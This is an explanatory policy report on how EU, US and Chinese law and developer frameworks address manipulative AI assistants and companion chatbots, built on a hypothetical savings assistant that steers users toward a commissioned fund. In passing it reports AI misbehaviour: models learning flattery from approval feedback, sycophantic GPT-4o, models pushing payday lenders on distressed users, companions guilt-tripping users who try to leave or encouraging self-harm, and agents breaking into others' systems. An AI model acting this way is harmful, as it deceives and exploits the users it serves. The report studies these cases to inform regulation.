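The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities (Article 5(1)(b)). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the penalties on 2 August 2025. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

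The European Commission explained how it interprets both bans in its February 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts. It divides Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must be met for the ban to apply.

| Condition | The Commission's reading | The savings assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Covers both developers and operators | Met |
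| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | The technique undermines free choice, for instance by exploiting a bias or misleading the person | Probably met if it plays on a fear of poverty, less clear if it only praises Fund A at length |
| The technique materially distorts behaviour, or aims to | It substantially reduces someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Depends on what the user would otherwise have bought |
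| Significant harm results, or is reasonably likely to | The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic | Depends on how much the user loses |

The Commission reads the word "purposefully" as covering manipulation that nobody intended, so a system can break the ban with a technique it learned by accident. One of the Commission's examples is a model that games human feedback, which is how training on approval can produce flattery. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the developer took suitable precautions. That defence has been harder to make since the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

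The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so it is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires the influence to be hidden.

The ban applies less clearly to an assistant that tells the truth selectively. The Commission points out that under EU consumer law, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. It also says that an informed decision requires knowing the available options and how the AI system may be affecting the person making it. A user who knows about neither the cheaper Fund B nor the commission on Fund A lacks both kinds of knowledge. A regulator could therefore reasonably argue that silence about Fund B can break the ban, though it would have an easier case against a false statement about fees.

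### Proving distortion and harm

A regulator also has to show a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. Nobody can observe what a particular customer would have bought after an honest conversation, but an experiment can measure the technique's effect across a group of customers.

In the online bookshop, instructions to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. So at least 34 of every 61 people who chose a sponsored book after the persuasion would not have done so without it. If an experiment with funds found a gap that large, the sales pitch would more likely than not have swayed any given buyer. The Commission accepts effects that are likely but haven't yet happened, so such an experiment could be strong evidence. The regulator would need the operator's system prompt to run it.

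The harm condition may be the bigger obstacle. If the user puts €20,000 into Fund A, which charges 1.25% a year, instead of a similar Fund B, which charges 0.5%, she pays about €150 more in the first year. If both funds grow by 5% a year before fees, she will have roughly €6,500 less after 20 years. The Commission tells regulators to consider how severe and lasting a harm is, whether it accumulates, how many victims there are and how vulnerable they are. But it also says that the effect on each individual must be significant. An operator that costs a million customers €150 each, or €150 million in total, might therefore stay below the threshold.

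Because the fines are high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective. It suggests that political targeting, for example, could affect citizens significantly without doing them "significant harm" in the legal sense. If so, an assistant that quietly favoured one candidate might escape the ban even if it changed votes.

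### Vulnerable users and companion apps

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Here the regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision, because the Act treats them as already less able to protect themselves. The regulator still has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm.

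The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, so the widow who misses having someone to make decisions with doesn't qualify under Article 5(1)(b) on that ground alone. Article 5(1)(a) could still cover her. If she were also 85 and losing her memory, and the assistant exploited this, Article 5(1)(b) would apply more naturally. The Commission's examples include systems that target older people with deceptive investment schemes.

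Another of the Commission's examples is software that targets people in poor districts with adverts for predatory financial products. The Commission adds that being heavily in debt, even temporarily, may count as a vulnerable situation. The models in *Just Ask for a Table* that promoted payday lenders to users in financial distress come close to this example. Their developers would also have some responsibility, because the Commission expects them to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

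Under the guidelines, the ban can also cover a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent in ways that could lead to suicidal behaviour. It does not cover a human-like companion app that makes people use it more but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The hint that kept people talking to Jessie for another minute or two would probably be lawful by itself under this test, but it might not be if an app used it every night on people who were already dependent.

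### Consumer law sets a lower bar

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may be a stronger constraint on the savings assistant. This older law bans misleading and aggressive sales practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. As the Commission acknowledges, it does not require significant harm, so a consumer authority would not have to establish whether losing €6,500 over 20 years is significant.

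Financial law can go further. EU rules on investment services forbid firms from keeping commissions from fund companies if they present their advice as independent. If the savings assistant claimed to be independent, keeping the commission could itself be an offence, and nobody would have to analyse the conversation to prove it.

Consumer law covers only commercial practices, so it wouldn't help someone whose assistant steered their vote. It also depends on an authority finding out about the practice. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national authority, but users of a manipulative assistant often don't suspect anything.

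### Duties on developers of the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and they can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code requires all signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

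It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The definition gives particular weight to long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence. One bank's assistant might reach too few people to qualify, but a popular model that hundreds of banks could use to manipulate their customers would fit better.

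The code also sets requirements for evidence. Signatories have to consider versions of a model with few or no safeguards as well as the versions most people use. They must also show that their tests are informative about behaviour outside the test, for instance by documenting how the two settings differ. Most persuasion experiments are weakest on this last point. The code suggests reporting how far human raters agree, which could reveal that their ratings are unreliable, since raters in Google's study agreed little about manipulative tactics.

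A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, but it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories send their risk reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI's public system cards have no tracked category for manipulation, but OpenAI may still have assessed it for the EU.

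### Enforcement so far

AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reported that, as of April 2026, no authority had taken formal action over a prohibited practice. It says national authorities can impose fines from August 2026, while Arthur Cox gives August 2025. The difference may reflect how slowly enforcement has started.

The Commission gained its own powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people and that the Commission could interview companies' staff.

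The European Commission's first known requests for information went to OpenAI and Anthropic, after incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission did not name manipulation as a subject. This priority is understandable because a break-in leaves an identifiable victim and technical records.

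Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026. They added two prohibited practices to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that both concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, so they don't cover manipulative advice.

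The amendments also delayed rules that could have mattered for elections. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that duties on many "high-risk" systems will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Act lists systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk.

### Companion laws in California and New York

US states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their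 losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a similar procedure for suicidal thoughts. It also requires reminders, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues, that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

The suicide provisions address a real danger, given how often chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs encouraged self-harm. The reminders seem less useful against manipulation, because users generally know they are talking to a chatbot and plain AI labels didn't reduce persuasion in experiments. Neither law restricts what a companion chatbot may say when a user tries to leave.

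An earlier version of SB 243 might have done so. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the service more. California's legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Both states also exempt customer service chatbots, so the savings assistant would normally fall outside their companion laws.

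### Federal inquiries, lawsuits and pre-emption

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they run their companion chatbots. The subjects include how the companies make money, measure engagement, design characters and test for harm (DLA Piper, 2025). The FTC used a power that allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so it was not accusing the companies of breaking the law.

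These are good questions because internal documents might show whether companies trained their companions to use the farewell tactics. As of June 2026, the FTC had not published its report. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the study would inform enforcement but signalled that the agency would be cautious at first.

The FTC can already act under federal law, which bans deceptive business practices, including omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decision. A hidden commission could qualify. The FTC has also pursued manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. But according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the agency has largely stopped bringing cases against AI companies over what their products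 can do. It also set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that it had accused of generating reviews with invented details.

Private lawsuits have made more progress. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement leaves open what the law requires of other companies.

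The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Other politicians want to stop states from passing their own AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. According to MLex, efforts to block state legislation were faltering by June 2026.

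### China's rules on human-like AI

China has national rules on emotional AI. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

China's measures apply to AI systems that imitate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interactions. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that these services may not give minors content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits. Providers that don't comply are liable, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent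 the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists concern about dependence as one reason for the rules.

The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft dealt with manipulation more directly than any of the American laws. It would have barred providers from using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions, designing services to make users dependent, or obstructing people who wanted to leave. Such a rule could cover both the farewell tactics and an assistant that told a widow it would worry less if she bought Fund A, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove a large loss.

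Such broad wording also gives officials a lot of discretion. The measures' aims include safeguarding national security, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A government that determines which decisions are "unreasonable" could use the same rule against a chatbot that discussed politics too freely.

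### What developers promise

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have rules on manipulation, but they attach different consequences to them.

| Developer | Main rule | What a worrying result leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | A capability level for harmful manipulation | A review before release of whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough |
| OpenAI | Rules on conduct and misuse, with no persuasion threshold since April 2025 | No set consequence for a high persuasion score |
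| Anthropic | Rules on how Claude may influence people, plus thresholds in its tests | A score within the range for one threshold did not prevent release |

Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels" to mark the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the level for manipulation as exploratory. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in direct conversations. Under the September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a relevant level needs a "safety case" before its public release, which is a detailed argument, with evidence, that Google has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google carries out the review itself. The bar of severe harm is also high, so a model that persuaded many people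 to buy a mediocre fund might never reach it.

OpenAI once had a stricter written rule. Its original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, graded models' persuasive ability as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored high with safeguards in place, and it had to stop developing one that scored critical. In 2024, GPT-4o scored borderline medium.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The revised version tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits the last criterion badly because it tends to work gradually and people can change their minds. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political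 campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told *Fortune* that the change looked like a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. OpenAI's alternative is to look for misuse after release, and its investigations have exposed several influence operations. But this approach won't reveal that a model has itself become manipulative. Nine days after OpenAI published the new framework, it began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

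Anthropic regulates Claude's individual replies through a constitution it published in January 2026. The constitution permits Claude to influence people by sharing evidence, giving sound arguments, and appealing to emotions or interests when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. Operators can restrict what Claude does, but they may not turn it against its users' basic interests. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

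This is the closest any of the three comes to banning the savings assistant's behaviour. But Claude doesn't always follow the rules, as Costello and colleagues found when they told it to promote conspiracy theories. Anthropic's test thresholds also provide limited reassurance. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with safeguards even though the version without them had reached the range for one threshold.

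Developers can change any of these rules, which weakens them. A voluntary rule can still have legal force if a company advertises it and then breaks it, because a false promise to consumers may count as deception. Developers may respond by making vaguer promises.

### A duty of loyalty

Many proposals would give AI agents, or the companies behind them, the kind of duty that lawyers owe their clients. A lawyer who takes a secret payment from the other side has broken this duty even if the client gets a good deal. This kind of duty fits process harm well because the conflict of interest is itself the wrong.

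A duty of loyalty would also make a breach easier to prove. An auditor could move the commission from Fund A to Fund B in the agent's instructions and see whether its recommendations switched to Fund B too. The auditor wouldn't need to know whether a customer had lost money, or whether a remark about pensions was fearmongering. A preference trained into the model would be harder to detect, since changing the instructions might not remove it.

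Before modern chatbots, the legal scholar Jack Balkin developed a version of this idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), arguing that companies entrusted with sensitive information should not use it against the people who provided it. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business that depends on targeted advertising can't easily be loyal to the people it targets. They feared that a vague duty would make such companies look trustworthy and delay stronger reforms.

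The criticism is persuasive if the duty is just a general promise to act in users' interests. It is weaker against a specific rule, such as a ban on taking commissions for recommendations, because a statute can make that rule override directors' duties to shareholders.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which agents owe the duty. People don't expect a car dealer's chatbot to recommend a competitor, and imposing the duty on every commercial agent would effectively ban automated sales staff. A narrower rule could apply to agents that present themselves as advisers or store confidential information about users. General-purpose assistants are hard to classify under such a rule because one conversation can move from writing a poem to planning a pension. For them, the duty might have to start when the assistant begins giving personal advice, as it does for people in some professions.

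In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Firms objected that the definition of such software was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### Disclosure, audits and limits on engagement

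Disclosing operators' incentives is cheaper and still lets businesses earn commissions, but its effect seems to depend heavily on the wording. "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect in the bookshop study, while quoting a chatbot's aim and instructions halved its influence. A useful rule would therefore require operators to state which recommendations they gain from, what they gain, and what they have told the assistant to do about it. A regulator could demand these facts without the rest of the prompt, which operators may reasonably want to keep from competitors. If the facts were also available in a standard machine-readable form, a user's own agent could take them into account without relying on the user to read another notice.

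Disclosure depends on the operator telling the truth, and an audit can check whether it does. To measure effects on beliefs, an auditor could randomly assign volunteers to use either the assistant that customers use or the same assistant without the operator's sales instructions. Any difference in beliefs between the groups would come from the instructions, so the effects of ordinary good advice wouldn't count against the operator.

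The cost of an audit depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to find. If ratings vary as much as in the PUPPET experiment, about 850 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference on a 100-point scale. A one-point difference would take about 7,600 per group. A large developer can afford this, but a small business can't repeat it every time it edits a prompt. Regulators could start with cheap automated comparisons of recommendations and save experiments with people for widely used assistants or suspicious results, but they would still have to decide how much influence to allow.

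Limits on optimising for engagement would target the incentive itself. A law could forbid developers to train companions to maximise conversation length, or to select new versions because users stay longer. Regulators could check training records and test reports without reading private chats. But people also return to products because they are useful, so a ban on considering how often people use a service would remove information that honest developers need. It would also miss the sycophancy that came from thumbs-up clicks, which measure approval rather than time.

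A narrower rule would protect the user's decision to leave. It could require an AI companion to end the conversation when the user says goodbye, without making them feel guilty, demanding an answer or hinting at something unsaid, except in emergencies. This would address only part of the problem, but researchers have measured that part, and a tester could check compliance in an afternoon.

### Free speech, vagueness and helpful persuasion

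In the United States, any of these rules may face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. AI companies can argue that a chatbot's replies are speech and that adults have a right to receive them. In the Character.AI case, the judge said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Because the case settled, no higher court will decide the question in that case.

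Even if the replies are speech, the government has considerable room to regulate sales. The Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, and courts often uphold requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. Balkin argues that the relationship matters, because the state can punish a lawyer for betraying a client even though the betrayal consists of words. These arguments should cover a savings assistant with a hidden commission.

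They are much weaker for politics. A law against "manipulative" political chatbots would let officials decide which arguments voters may hear, and the party in power could abuse it. A safer rule would require an assistant to disclose when its operator has told it to favour a candidate. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on political spending by companies but upheld a requirement that political adverts identify who is responsible for them.

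Vagueness is a fair objection to any law that lists forbidden tactics. If experts and ordinary people can't agree on whether a reply contains a guilt trip, a developer can't reliably train a model to avoid one, and might make all its replies bland. The EU reduces this risk by requiring significant harm, but that leaves a lot of manipulation outside its ban. Rules about commissions, concealed instructions or replies to a goodbye are easier to apply because they depend on facts that people can check. They will miss some new forms of manipulation, so there is still a case for also having a general ban on the worst conduct.

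A badly written law could also stop AI from persuading people for their own good. Models have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and a doctor's AI assistant should be able to argue hard against smoking. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, which the ban doesn't cover because the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm. That may be too lenient, since bypassing someone's reasoning is wrong even when the purpose is good. Patients who want this kind of help can agree to it beforehand, and the others can still hear the evidence about smoking.
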